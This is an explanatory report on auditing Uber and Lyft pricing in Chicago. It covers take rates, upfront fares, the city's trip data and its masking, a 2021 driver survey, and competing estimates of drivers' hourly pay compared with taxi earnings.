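# Auditing ride-hailing prices: driver pay gaps and the comparison with taxi fares

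## How ride-hailing fares and driver pay are set, and what an audit is

Ride-hailing platforms match passengers with drivers through a phone app and set both the fare and the driver's pay. Uber launched in 2009 and Lyft in 2012, and the two now control roughly 95 percent of the American market, according to Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026). Chicago, whose public records supply much of the evidence on the subject, calls these companies transportation network providers (TNPs). Neither Uber nor Lyft publishes the algorithm it uses to set fares and pay, so researchers, journalists and unions who want to know whether the results are fair have to work backwards from the fares and pay they can observe.

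### From the taxi meter to the upfront price

A taxi meter, such as Chicago's, adds up a starting charge, a charge for distance and a charge for time. The rates are set through a public regulatory process, as Gardner notes in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*, so anyone who knows the rates and the route can check the fare. If a meter starts at $3 and adds $2 a mile and 25 cents a minute, a trip of 6 miles and 20 minutes costs $3 + $12 + $5 = $20. The driver may owe rent on the cab, but no platform takes a share of the fare.

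Uber began in much the same way. Its app calculated the fare from time and distance and billed the passenger electronically, according to *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko. The company then kept a fixed percentage of the fare. In Britain this was 20 percent and later 25, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, a study of British Uber drivers' pay by Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025). The share of the fare that a platform keeps is called its take rate. If a platform charges the taxi's rates for the invented trip and keeps 25 percent, the passenger pays $20 and the driver gets $15.

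Surge pricing raises fares when and where requests outrun the available drivers. Uber's *How surge pricing works* gives its purpose as making sure that people who need a ride can get one. Some passengers pay the higher price and others wait for it to fall. In its older form, surge is a visible multiplier on the standard rates. At a multiplier of 1.5, the example trip costs $30, of which the driver gets $22.50 and the platform $7.50. Both amounts rise in proportion, so the platform's take rate stays at 25 percent.

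The standard surge was historically a multiplier, but Uber has since built a driver surge that adds a sum of money to the driver's pay instead. *Driver Surge Pricing* sets out the theory behind this change. Depending on the city, a driver may now see a multiplier, an added amount, or a single fare that includes the surge. An auditor who sees only the combined fare cannot tell how much of it is surge.

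Upfront pricing did more to change the relation between fare and pay. The platform uses an undisclosed method to set a single fare, which it quotes before the trip. Uber introduced this for passengers in some markets in June 2016 but kept paying drivers by the mile and minute. At first, the company attributed any gap between the two to forecasting error. A spokesman told Fortune (2016) that "no predictive model is 100% perfect", and that Uber more often underestimated a route and had to make up the difference itself. In May 2017, Uber acknowledged that in 14 large markets it could raise a fare for reasons such as destination and time of day without raising the driver's pay. Its head of product said the system used past rides to judge what customers were willing to pay. Morris noted in *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers* (2017) that this appeared to contradict the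 earlier account. Uber denied that it profiled riders by their apparent wealth.

If the platform quotes the passenger $26 for the invented trip and still pays the driver $15 for miles and minutes, it keeps $11, or 42 percent. If it quotes $13, it loses $2. Uber told California drivers in a notice that, instead of charging a 25 percent service fee, it would keep whatever the rider paid minus whatever the driver earned, so its take rate would vary from trip to trip.

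The driver's side changed later. Uber's page on Upfront Fares dates the first American cities to 2021 and tells drivers that the company will no longer post set rates for time and distance, since they can see the pay for each trip before accepting it. The scheme had reached 24 cities by the time of The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022). Uber named some of the ingredients, among them estimated length and duration, demand at the destination and surge, but did not answer when The Markup asked whether the list was complete. London followed in early 2023. For some years both systems ran at once, and drivers in *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) complained about each: those with a rate card had to do sums in their heads, and one with upfront pay described earning about $13 for a trip with an hour in traffic. (Uber's position is that pay goes up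 if unexpected traffic makes a trip much longer.)

The passenger's price and the driver's pay are now based on partly different information. Uber explained in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that it locks in the passenger's price before the passenger presses "request", but the driver's pay depends in part on the driver's distance from the pickup. For the invented trip, a nearby driver might therefore get $14 and a more distant one $17, while the passenger would pay $26 either way.

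| How the platform or taxi sets the price | Passenger pays | Driver gets | Platform keeps | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi meter | $20.00 | $20.00 | no platform | none |
| Platform rate card | $20.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 | 25% |
| Rate card with 1.5 surge | $30.00 | $22.50 | $7.50 | 25% |
| Upfront fare, driver paid by mile and minute | $26.00 | $15.00 | $11.00 | 42% |
| Upfront fare and pay, driver nearby | $26.00 | $14.00 | $12.00 | 46% |
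| Upfront fare and pay, driver farther off | $26.00 | $17.00 | $9.00 | 35% |

How much a driver's own history affects the calculation is disputed. In early 2024, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company had moved from flat rates to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". A spokesperson later told Computer Weekly that Khosrowshahi had meant matching drivers with trips they like, and that Uber does not use personal data to set individual prices (*Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*).

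### What goes into a take rate

The take rate, the share of a passenger's payment that the company keeps, depends on which charges are counted in that payment. A driver in Columbus, Ohio, showed The Markup a 20.9-mile trip for which the passenger paid about $30. The driver earned $14.55, Uber kept $13.49 and the rest was sales tax. Uber's share was 45 percent of everything the passenger paid, but 48 percent of the trip fare, which is the charge for the ride itself before tip and additional charges (taxes, fees and tolls). Uber replied that the driver's trips were not necessarily representative.

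Insurance makes a much bigger difference. Consumer Reports put the two companies' take rates at between 43 and 49.5 percent in its 2026 tests, while Uber responded that its American rate is around 20 percent. Much of the gap comes from insurance for rideshare trips, which Uber subtracts before calculating its share and Consumer Reports does not. Uber put that cost at 14 percent of an average fare in Colorado and 31 percent in California. If $4 of the invented $26 fare went to insurance, subtracting it would lower the platform's share with the nearby driver from 46 to 31 percent without changing what anyone paid or received.

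Researchers also differ on how to treat trips on which the platform loses money. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) divided the platform's fees by the passenger's price minus tips and excluded every trip with a negative result, which raises the average. Binns and colleagues kept such trips, so the two studies' averages are not directly comparable.

### What an algorithm audit is

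An algorithm audit is an independent assessment of a system against a stated expectation, done to hold someone to account. For ride-hailing, the expectation might be that drivers of different races earn the same for the same work. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which concerns software for analyzing DNA evidence, takes this definition from Birhane and colleagues. The idea of auditing platforms this way goes back at least to *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), in which Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues set out research designs for detecting discrimination online.

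Some audits are done with the company's help. The auditors may be its own staff or a firm it hires, and they can read design documents and question engineers. Academics can work this way too. *Access Denied* (2025) cites researchers who worked with the Danish government to audit its model for predicting long-term unemployment. Auditors who get this access give up some independence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) notes the weakness that auditors picked and paid by a platform rely on documents it provides, whereas outside researchers are free to observe what a live system does.

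An outside audit is done without the company's invitation or help. (Terms vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an auditor the company hires, while Binns and colleagues use it for their own uninvited audit.) Outside auditors mostly infer an algorithm's behavior from its outputs, which tells them little about the mechanism, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes. They may establish that a fare was high without knowing why. Auditors of Uber and Lyft rarely have an alternative. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' pricing for the city of San Francisco, told Consumer Reports that the companies do not allow independent audits. Voluntary disclosure has also shrunk. Uber published its global take rate every quarter until 2025, according to the labor advocacy group NELP (2025).

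Outside auditors have three sources of data:

- Public records. Chicago and New York require platforms to report their trips. The files are enormous, but they hold only what the city asks for.
- Prices collected from the apps. Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers look up the same routes at nearly the same moment. The auditor chooses the routes and the timing, though Uber objects that two requests made seconds apart are different trips.
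- Data supplied by drivers. Binns and colleagues obtained the records of 258 British drivers, covering 1.5 million trips, through the legal right to a copy of one's own data. Calacci and colleagues had 45 drivers link their Uber accounts to a web tool. Such records can show fare and pay for the same trip, which neither passenger nor driver normally sees. The drivers are volunteers, however, and people with a grievance may be readier to volunteer.

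### Two questions, and a study that asks both

The first question is whether drivers grouped by race, health insurance or time on the job earn different amounts. Such a difference is a pay disparity, whatever its cause. The second question is whether platform fares exceed taxi fares. This is hard to answer because a passenger takes a given trip by only one service, so nobody observes the counterfactual fare, which is what the trip would have cost on the other service.

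*Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Yuhan Liu, Yuhan Zheng, Siyuan Zhang and Lydia T. Liu, examines both questions for Chicago. They presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They used a 2021 city survey in which drivers reported their own earnings and circumstances, and the city's records of ride-hailing and taxi trips to study fares. They trained a replica model, a statistical model that learns from recorded trips to predict what the platform's algorithm would charge, and used it to estimate what the platform would have charged for trips people took by taxi.

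### How to read the statistics

Both questions require comparing averages or distributions in data that vary a great deal by chance. Suppose a researcher surveys 100 drivers from each of two groups and finds average hourly pay of $16.00 in one and $14.50 in the other. Within each group, hourly pay has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of $6. The researcher needs to know whether the $1.50 gap could be due to chance.

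The researcher tests a null hypothesis, which here is that the two groups have the same average pay among all drivers, surveyed or not. The p-value, about 0.08 in this example, is the probability of getting a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, the threshold Liu and colleagues used for fares, so this researcher fails to reject it. The calculation assumes that the groups have the same average pay, so 0.08 is not the probability that they do.

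A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the true gap, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated surveys. Here the interval runs from about −$0.17 to $3.17 an hour. It includes zero, which is consistent with the failure to reject equal pay, but it also includes $3, which would come to $6,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The survey is compatible with both equal pay and a serious disparity, so it would be a mistake to report that it had found equality. If the researcher surveyed 400 drivers from each group and found the same averages and spread, the gap would still be $1.50, but the p-value would drop to about 0.0004 and the interval would narrow to between $0.67 and $2.33. The first survey was too small to distinguish a gap of that size from luck.

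Very large datasets create the opposite problem. If a million taxi fares are compared with a million platform fares, each with a standard deviation of $10, a five-cent difference in the average fare also yields a p-value of about 0.0004. Chicago's trip records are on this scale, so for fares the size of a difference matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

A null hypothesis can also have a direction, and readers need to know it to interpret a failure to reject the null. An auditor who suspects overcharging would take as the null that platform fares are on average no higher than taxi fares, and try to reject it. Failing to reject it leaves overcharging unproven, but does not show that platforms are as cheap as taxis or cheaper. If the null is instead that platform fares are on average at least as high as taxi fares, an auditor who fails to reject it has not ruled out overcharging.

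Linear regression estimates how an outcome moves with several factors at once. For fares the equation might be

fare = a + b × miles + c × minutes + error

and the method picks the values of a, b and c that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Given enough trips on the invented taxi meter, it would recover the $3, the $2 and the 25 cents exactly. With upfront fares it finds average rates, and the errors absorb whatever the equation leaves out, such as surge. For driver pay, the researcher can enter hours worked and years on the platform along with a marker for group membership. The number attached to the marker is then the estimated pay gap between drivers with the same hours and the same experience. It adjusts only for what the researcher enters. If one group does more airport runs and the survey never asked about airports, the effect of those runs ends up in the number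 for the group.

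## What Chicago's public records show and leave out

Liu and colleagues took all their data from Chicago's open data portal. The ride-hailing and taxi trip files contain fares but nothing about a driver's race, health insurance or earnings. The 2021 driver survey covers all three, but no published record connects a respondent to a trip.

### Ride-hailing and taxi trips

Chicago publishes the trips that platforms report under a city ordinance, but masks some details. Each row of the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* file for 2023 and 2024 records one trip. It gives the start and end times, duration in seconds, distance in miles, approximate start and end locations, fare, tip, additional charges and total. Most of these columns also appear in the city's file for 2018 to 2022.

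Liu and colleagues removed carpool trips and "all the trips after January 2024", which left 81,274,469 rows. The wording could mean that they kept January 2024, in which case their ride-hailing data cover 13 months and their taxi data 12. The term "carpool" is also ambiguous. Schneider, whose website charts Chicago's taxi and ride-hailing records, separates trips that strangers shared from trips on which the passenger agreed to share but rode alone. If Liu and colleagues kept the second kind, the replica model was trained partly on fares set for shared rides.

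Taxi companies report trips to the city, which regulates them. The City of Chicago's *Taxi Trips (2013-2023)* file resembles the ride-hailing one, but it also lists tolls separately and includes an identifier that links each cab's trips without revealing its medallion (license) number. Liu and colleagues dropped trips from before 2023 and trips with a toll or an invalid distance, which left 5,808,081 taxi trips, or one for every 14 ride-hailing trips. The city says that companies do not report all trips but believes they report most. According to Schneider, the city stopped publishing taxi trips in 2017 because of inconsistencies and resumed in 2019.

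Liu and colleagues cleaned the taxi and ride-hailing files unevenly. They describe checking for invalid distances only in the taxi file, although Schneider finds bad records in both, such as a $1,000 fare for a one-mile trip. They also removed taxi trips with tolls, but could not have removed ride-hailing trips in the same way, because the ride-hailing file combines tolls with taxes and fees as additional charges. Since they ran the fare comparison on taxi trips, its result applies to taxi trips without tolls, which probably excludes some of the longer ones.

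### What the masking does

To protect passengers' privacy, the city rounds each ride-hailing fare to the nearest $2.50, each tip to the nearest dollar, and start and end times to the nearest 15 minutes. It also withholds some locations.

The invented $26 trip from the previous section would appear in the file as $25, as would any trip with a fare between $23.75 and $26.25. If true fares are spread evenly within each such band, the rounding error *e* is equally likely to fall anywhere from −$1.25 to $1.25. Its average is zero and its variance is

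(1 / 2.50) × ∫ e² de, from −1.25 to 1.25, = 2.50² / 12 ≈ 0.52

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about $0.72.

An error of that size hardly matters for averages over many trips. Across 10,000 trips the errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by less than a cent. Rounding matters more for short trips, since a published fare of $5 could be anything from $3.75 to $6.25. The errors also don't cancel when many trips have the same true fare. If a platform had a minimum fare of $6, every trip at the minimum would appear as $5, and averaging more of them would not remove the $1 error. The city's description of the taxi file mentions no rounding of fares, so a comparison of the two services sets rounded ride-hailing fares against unrounded taxi fares.

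Rounding trip times obscures surge pricing more than trip length, because the file gives each trip's duration separately in seconds. A trip listed at 5:15 p.m. could have begun between about 5:08 and 5:22. If surge pricing ran from 5:10 to 5:20, surge trips would have the same listed time as trips just before and after the surge. An auditor would see a mixture of high and ordinary fares and couldn't use the listed times to separate them.

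Locations are harder to deal with, because the city masks them selectively. It normally gives the census tract, one of 866 small statistical areas in Chicago, for each end of a trip. When two or fewer trips run between the same pair of tracts in the same 15 minutes, the city withholds both tracts and gives only the community areas, of which there are 77. Mucci and Erhardt (2022), in *Ride-Hailing Data Suppression and Exclusion Strategies Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, examined weekday trips from November 2018 through February 2020 and found that this rule had removed the tracts from 20 percent of trips, counting only those that stayed within Chicago. Another 14 percent began or ended outside the city.

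Most researchers had discarded both groups. Mucci and Erhardt showed that this makes the average trip look shorter and cheaper than it is, and that it removes a far larger share of trips from some neighborhoods than from others. On the south and west sides, which tend to have lower incomes, the rule hid the tracts of more than half of all trips. Trips with full locations cluster downtown and on the wealthier north side. Mucci and Erhardt recommend keeping the masked trips and working with larger areas. Whether to keep them matters for the 2024 study because its replica model takes pickup and drop-off locations as inputs. A model that needed census tracts would be trained mostly on trips from the busy parts of the city.

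### What the city holds but does not publish

The platforms give the city far more data than appears on the portal. The City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers Rules* (2020) require them to supply data on eight subjects. Under the city's *TNP Reporting Manual* (2020), they submit five files every month, on trips, drivers, sessions, vehicles and compensation. They provide the other three, on trip requests, locations and communications, only when the city asks.

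| Information | Published trip file | Files the platforms give the city |
|---|---|---|
| Which company | no | yes |
| Which driver | no | driver's license number |
| Driver's pay | no | for each trip, or in the compensation file |
| Whether surge applied | no | no such field in the trip or request file |
| Passenger's wait for the car | no | request and arrival times, if the city asks for the request file |
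| Driver's time between trips | no | can be worked out from log-in, log-off and trip times |
| Price quoted on a request that led to no trip | no | in the request file, if the city asks |
| Price seen by someone who then requested nothing | no | not in the request file |

The first gap is that the published file doesn't identify which company provided each trip, although Uber and Lyft each have their own pricing algorithm. Any replica model trained on the file therefore imitates a blend of algorithms, and it could miss overcharging by one company if the other was cheap.

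Even the confidential trip file has no field for a surge multiplier or surge amount. City of Chicago specifications for that file call for the fare to the cent, exact times, and coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 meters). They also separate tolls, government taxes and the platform's own fees, which the public file combines. Without a surge field, city analysts, like outsiders, would have to infer surge from fares that look high for their distance and time.

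Less obviously, the public file also omits prices that passengers declined. Suppose a platform quotes one person $26 for a trip and another person $34 for the same trip, and the second takes the bus. The public file will show only one trip, at about $26. Because recorded fares are the ones people accepted, they are probably lower on average than the fares people were offered. The confidential request file would fill part of this gap. The City of Chicago's *Trip Request* specifications include the price quoted and one of five outcomes: a completed trip, no driver accepting, a cancellation by the passenger, a cancellation by the driver, or a passenger who did not show up. None of these outcomes covers someone who looks at the price and closes the app without requesting a ride.

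The most useful confidential file for studying drivers is the one on sessions. The City of Chicago specifications define a session as the period when a driver is available for trip requests. For each session, the platform reports the start and end times, the total miles driven and the miles driven with a passenger. An analyst can join this file to the trip file through the driver's license number to measure both session time (all the time a driver is logged in, including waiting) and trip time (the time with a passenger in the car). With the published trip data, an analyst can measure only trip time, and not for any particular driver.

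The consulting firm Crowe had access to these confidential files when it estimated drivers' earnings for the City of Chicago's *Public Passenger Vehicle (PPV) Study Reports* (2023). It found inconsistencies and quality problems and had to agree on filters and corrections with the city, so the confidential data are not an error-free benchmark either. Crowe also noted that Chicago doesn't collect shift times from taxis, so the city's records, published or confidential, can't be used to calculate a taxi driver's pay per hour logged in.

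### New York's alternative

New York City publishes more than Chicago does. Its trip records for the large ride-hailing companies list both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Schneider notes that they also identify the company, unlike Chicago's. If the invented trip had taken place in New York, a researcher could calculate the gap between the $26 fare and the $14 pay from public records alone. In Chicago, the same calculation requires access to confidential data or a driver willing to share records.

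New York's records would be less useful for studying race. Neither city's published trip records include the driver's race or health insurance, so an auditor can study how the platforms split fares with drivers but not whether that split differs between groups of drivers.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Chicago has reorganized its files since Liu and colleagues used them. The taxi file stops at the end of 2023, and the City of Chicago's *Taxi Trips (2024-)* (2024) continues it with the same masking and warning about unreported trips. The ride-hailing file stops at the end of 2024. Its successor, the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* (2025), also rounds fares, tips and times, so repeating the study on current trips would involve the same $0.72 error.

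The city also publishes a separate *Transportation Network Providers* file on drivers, with one record per driver for each month the driver was eligible to work. It added three columns to this file in May 2025 and corrected the number of trips per driver that July, so earlier analyses of those counts may need redoing. Slee (2026), in *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, notes that the file does not include drivers' earnings or the time they spend waiting for requests or driving to pickups.

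Chicago's public records show how quickly drivers come and go. By Slee's count, the city had 59,827 active ride-hailing drivers in September 2026, and about 57 percent of those active a year earlier were no longer active. Most of the drivers who answered the city's 2021 survey have probably stopped driving for ride-hailing companies since then.

### The 2021 driver survey

Chicago's Department of Business Affairs and Consumer Protection ran the survey online from March 10 to April 1, 2021, to hear from drivers for the industry study that Crowe was preparing. It covered taxi, ride-hailing and livery drivers (chauffeurs of hired cars other than taxis), according to the City of Chicago's *Public Passenger Vehicle Chauffeur Survey* (2022) page. The city received 7,021 responses. It removed identifying details from free-text answers but otherwise published the responses as submitted, so any errors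 or exaggerations remain.

The survey describes drivers' pay at an unusual time, about a year into the pandemic. Between March and April 2020, the number of active ride-hailing drivers in Chicago fell by 73 percent and the number of active taxi drivers by 84 percent, according to Crowe. The fares in the study come from 2023, so a low wage in the survey and a high fare in the study would not show that the platforms were keeping the difference.

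The 73 questions covered demographics, working schedules and average earnings. Liu and colleagues discarded blank answers separately for each characteristic they examined. They do not mention filtering by type of driver, so their analysis may include drivers who never worked for a platform. Most characteristics, including race and time on the platform, had nearly 3,000 usable answers, or about 43 percent of all responses. Education and health insurance had at most 1,600, or 23 percent. If the people who skipped a question earned more or less than those who answered it, the results are biased, and surveying more people would not fix this if they skipped questions in the same way. The study also reports hourly earnings in bands, such as "$12–13" or "under $10", so it does not show differences within a band.

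Despite these weaknesses, the survey includes drivers' race and health insurance, which even the confidential records lack. The City of Chicago's specifications for the driver file list the driver's name, license, start and end dates, and status as an employee or contractor. The city could use the start dates and pay records to check whether pay differs by time on the platform, but it would have to ask drivers about their race and insurance before it could compare pay by either.

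## What counts as a driver's hourly pay

Platforms pay drivers by the trip, so a driver's hourly pay has to be calculated. This requires deciding which payments to count, which hours to divide them by, and whether to deduct the driver's costs. Those decisions can change the result by a factor of three for the same driver and trips.

### One day's work, counted several ways

Suppose a driver takes in $220 over 10 hours logged in to the app. The driver has passengers in the car for 5.5 of those hours, spends 2 hours driving to pickups and waits for the other 2.5. One hour of the waiting does not lead to a trip, because the driver declines an offer or logs off. The car covers 170 miles, 110 of them with passengers. Running it costs 58 cents a mile, the rate that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allowed for business driving in 2019.

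| Hours counted | Costs deducted | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trip time (5.5) | none | $40.00 |
| From accepting a trip to drop-off (7.5) | none | $29.33 |
| The same, plus waiting that led to a trip (9) | none | $24.44 |
| Session time (10) | none | $22.00 |
| Session time (10) | 110 passenger miles, $63.80 | $15.62 |
| Session time (10) | all 170 miles, $98.60 | $12.14 |

Pay per session hour equals pay per trip hour multiplied by the utilization rate, which is the share of session time that the driver spends with a passenger. Here the rate is 55 percent, so $40 per trip hour is $22 per session hour.

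Hourly pay also depends on which payments are counted. If $20 of the $220 came from tips, leaving them out would lower the figure to $20 per session hour. Using what passengers paid instead of what the driver received causes a bigger error. If passengers paid $340 for these trips, a researcher with only Chicago's public trip file would calculate $61.82 per trip hour, which is over 50 percent too high.

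Real drivers' pay varies just as widely with the definition. Parrott and Reich (2024), in *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standard Options*, used Uber and Lyft's records of more than 18 million trips in Minnesota in 2022. For drivers in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area who worked at least 10 hours a week, average pay without tips was $52.94 per trip hour. Including the drive to the pickup lowered it to $34.92, and adding waiting time lowered it to $30.27. Deducting the IRS rate for every mile left $14.48.

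### What company records show for Chicago

The most detailed evidence for Chicago comes from Crowe's 2023 study for the City of Chicago. The city had subpoenaed the platforms' records for 12 separate weeks of 2018 to 2020. Crowe could therefore divide what two platforms paid each driver by both trip time and session time. It counted trip pay, tips, bonuses and tolls. (Counting tolls overstates pay if the platform is only refunding money the driver has spent.)

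Crowe counted a driver as full-time in any week with at least 30 hours of trip time. About 3 percent of drivers met that standard, and Parrott and Reich estimate that these drivers worked 50 to 60 hours in total. About 20 percent of drivers reached 30 hours of session time. The table shows the percentage of drivers in each band of pay before expenses.

| Average hourly pay | Full-time, by trip time | Full-time, by session time | Part-time, by trip time | Part-time, by session time |
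|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| $11–20 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 33.4 |
| $21–30 | 9.1 | 69.2 | 12.0 | 38.6 |
| $31–40 | 65.3 | 12.2 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| $41–50 | 22.6 | 0.5 | 21.8 | 3.2 |
| $51–60 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Over $60 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Almost no drivers earned $20 an hour or less when pay was measured by trip time, but 18 percent of full-time drivers and 41 percent of part-time drivers did when it was measured by session time. Part-time drivers were also more likely to earn over $50 per trip hour. Crowe suggests this may be because some of them drive only when pay is best.

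Utilization across all drivers ranged from 32 to 64 percent. At $40 per trip hour, drivers would earn between $12.80 and $25.60 per session hour. The low of 32 percent came in April 2020, just after Illinois ordered residents to stay at home. The next lowest rates, 41 to 46 percent, were all in the weeks around New Year. The city chose the first week of each quarter, so half of its 12 weeks contain either New Year's Day or the Fourth of July, and three fall in the pandemic. The records are therefore good evidence of how much the definition of an hour affects measured pay, but weaker evidence of what drivers earned in an ordinary week.

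Chicago collects no data on drivers' expenses. Crowe estimated them by multiplying the average full-time driver's 737 passenger miles a week by 58 cents, which gives $427 a week or $12.10 per trip hour. As Crowe acknowledges, this estimate leaves out the miles driven to pickups and between trips. In the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, Parrott and Reich estimated that passenger miles were 72 percent of all miles. If the proportion were the same in Chicago, the weekly cost would be nearly $600. But 58 cents a mile may be too high for a driver with an economical car.

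The study's best-known result, that no full-time ride-hailing driver earned less than $20 an hour after expenses, does not match its own tables. In the tables, 9.1 percent of these drivers earned $8.90 to $17.90 per trip hour after expenses. The result apparently comes from the figures before expenses, where no full-time driver earned less than $20. The weekly average of $1,077 before expenses is also doubtful. Crowe reports that 72 percent of full-time drivers earned between $1,001 and $1,500 a week and another 19 percent earned more. If drivers were spread evenly within the bands, the average would be about $1,300.

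Parrott and Reich criticized Crowe for emphasizing trip time and counting only passenger miles, but their correction goes too far. They concluded that most full-time drivers in Chicago netted less than $5.50 per session hour. In Crowe's session data, 82 percent of these drivers earned at least $21 per session hour before expenses. A driver earning $21 would net $5.50 only with costs of $15.50 an hour, which means driving about 27 miles each hour at 58 cents a mile. Full-time drivers averaged about 21 miles per hour with passengers in the car, so they could hardly have averaged 27 over a session that included waiting.

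### Why taxi drivers' earnings are hard to compare

Most full-time taxi drivers in Crowe's study earned between $51 and $80 per trip hour before expenses. Crowe put their average weekly income after expenses at $1,948, three times the $650 it reported for ride-hailing drivers. There are several reasons to doubt that the real gap was that large.

The taxi figures cover trip time only, because the city has no data on shift times. A ride-hailing driver who earns $35 per trip hour with 55 percent utilization gets $19.25 per session hour. A taxi driver earning $65 per trip hour would get about the same if the cab had a passenger for 30 percent of the shift. Cabs may have been busier than that, but the city's records are not enough to check. The taxi averages also come from very few drivers, because only 4 to 254 a week met the full-time standard.

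Another weakness is that Crowe did not deduct lease payments separately. It assumed that the IRS rate of 58 cents a mile, an estimate of what it costs to run a car for business, would cover the lease or loan along with fuel, maintenance and insurance. For the average full-time taxi driver, who drove 556 passenger miles a week, that comes to $322. The city had no figures on what drivers pay to lease a cab, but if a driver paid $500 a week, the lease alone would exceed Crowe's estimate of all costs. Drivers who owned their cabs would not have this expense, so the size of the error depends on how many drivers leased and how much they paid.

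### Rebuilding drivers' days from anonymous trips

Researchers without access to confidential records can't tell which trips the same driver made. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, tried to get around this by assigning the trips in Chicago's public file to simulated drivers. They assumed that a driver's next trip usually starts soon after the last one ends, and near the same place. Their algorithm works as follows:

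1. Pick an unassigned trip at random and give it to a new simulated driver.
2. List the unassigned trips that start within 15 minutes of the end of that trip and within a mile of its drop-off point.
3. Choose one of them at random and add it to the driver's day.
4. Repeat from the end of the new trip until no trip qualifies or the driver reaches 8 hours or 25 trips.
5. Start again with another driver, until no trips remain.

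Dang and colleagues simulated drivers for one August week in 2019 and one in 2023, then kept those who made more than two trips a day. A clustering algorithm sorted these drivers into groups with similar fares, locations, distances and times of day, giving 9 groups for 2019 and 11 for 2023.

The 2023 group with the most airport trips took in $21.28 a trip, while a group that worked largely on the South Side and Far Southeast Side took in $12.74. The study's text gives the second figure as an hourly rate, but its results table lists it as the amount per trip, with an estimate of $26.76 an hour. Dang and colleagues also compared areas directly, without the simulation. In 2019, trips in the central area brought in 7 to 13 percent more per driving hour than trips in the cheapest area. In 2023, they brought in 30 to 40 percent more than trips on the Far Southwest Side.

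Late-night driving also appeared to pay better, but how much better depends on whether waiting time counts. In 2019, a group that drove mostly between midnight and 3 a.m. took in $57.89 per driving hour, 20 percent more than the group with the most trips, whose work was spread over the day. The public file has no waiting times, so Dang and colleagues also estimated hourly earnings by adding 15 minutes to every trip. By that estimate, the night group took in only 3 percent more per hour.

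All of these "earnings" are passenger payments. Dang and colleagues used the trip total, which includes the platform's share, taxes and fees, and they acknowledge that drivers' pay is lower. For the South Side group, the total was $88.91 a day, of which $68.96 was trip fares. If the platform kept 29.3 percent of those fares, Uber's global take rate in mid-2023, the driver would get about $49 plus tips. NELP cites a Columbia Business School estimate that Uber's take rate had reached 42 percent by the end of 2024. At that rate, the driver would get about $40 plus tips.

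Using the trip total also distorts comparisons between areas. Chicago's tax on ride-hailing trips depends partly on location and ranges from $0.53 to $7.88, according to the City of Chicago. Roughly a quarter of the per-trip difference between the airport group and the South Side group comes from tips and additional charges, not from fares. The Illinois Economic Policy Institute's *Improving Labor Standards for Uber and Lyft Drivers in Chicago* estimated pay by assuming drivers receive 75 percent of the base fare. That removes the taxes, but a fixed share cannot show whether platforms split fares differently by neighborhood, which upfront pricing allows.

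The simulated workdays are less reliable than the fares. The algorithm produced 364,452 drivers for the 2019 week, whereas company records show about 55,000 real drivers in comparable weeks of that year. The difference is partly because a person who worked five days would appear as at least five simulated drivers. But even if all 55,000 had driven every day of the week, they would have worked only 385,000 days in total, and most drivers were part-time. The algorithm counts a new driver after any gap longer than 15 minutes, so it has probably split many real workdays into several.

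That rule also prevents the simulation from finding drivers who wait a long time between trips, and long waits are a main cause of low pay per session hour. The city's masking of times and locations adds further error, because it rounds trip times to an interval as long as the algorithm's time limit. The study therefore gives stronger evidence about where passengers paid less per hour of driving than about which kinds of driver earned less. Dang and colleagues note that they had no real driver records to check the simulation against.

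### The dispute over waiting time

Both sides of the debate over drivers' pay have published figures for Chicago. The Illinois Coalition for Independent Work, using data from Uber, Lyft and two delivery companies, put average earnings in the first half of 2021 at $36.63 an hour, including tips. It counted time from when a driver accepted a trip or delivery and deducted no costs, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Study: Chicago App-Based Drivers Earn More than Double the Chicago Minimum Wage*. Manzo and Bruno, in *On-Demand Workers, Sub-Minimum Wages*, had estimated $12.30 to $13.62 an hour after expenses and taxes.

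Platforms and their supporters object to counting session time because a driver can be logged in without working for that platform. The driver may have Uber and Lyft open at once, be delivering food, or be at home turning down every offer. If an hour counts once for each app, hourly pay will look too low.

Drivers' advocates answer that availability is part of the job. Passengers get a car within minutes because drivers nearby are waiting without pay. NELP's *App-Based Workers Speak* (2021) argues that up to half of working time is unpaid, which is consistent with the utilization rates in Chicago's records.

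Company records can show how often drivers run two ride-hailing apps at once. About a quarter of the drivers in Crowe's data had worked for both platforms at some point, but only 1.2 percent of session hours overlapped (107,675 of 9.1 million), or 2.4 percent for full-time drivers. Counting the overlapping hours once would raise the invented driver's $22 per session hour to about $22.27. In Minnesota, Parrott and Reich found that only 0.5 percent of trips involved overlapping time before the pickup. Using Uber and Lyft at the same time therefore explains very little of the gap between trip-hour and session-hour pay.

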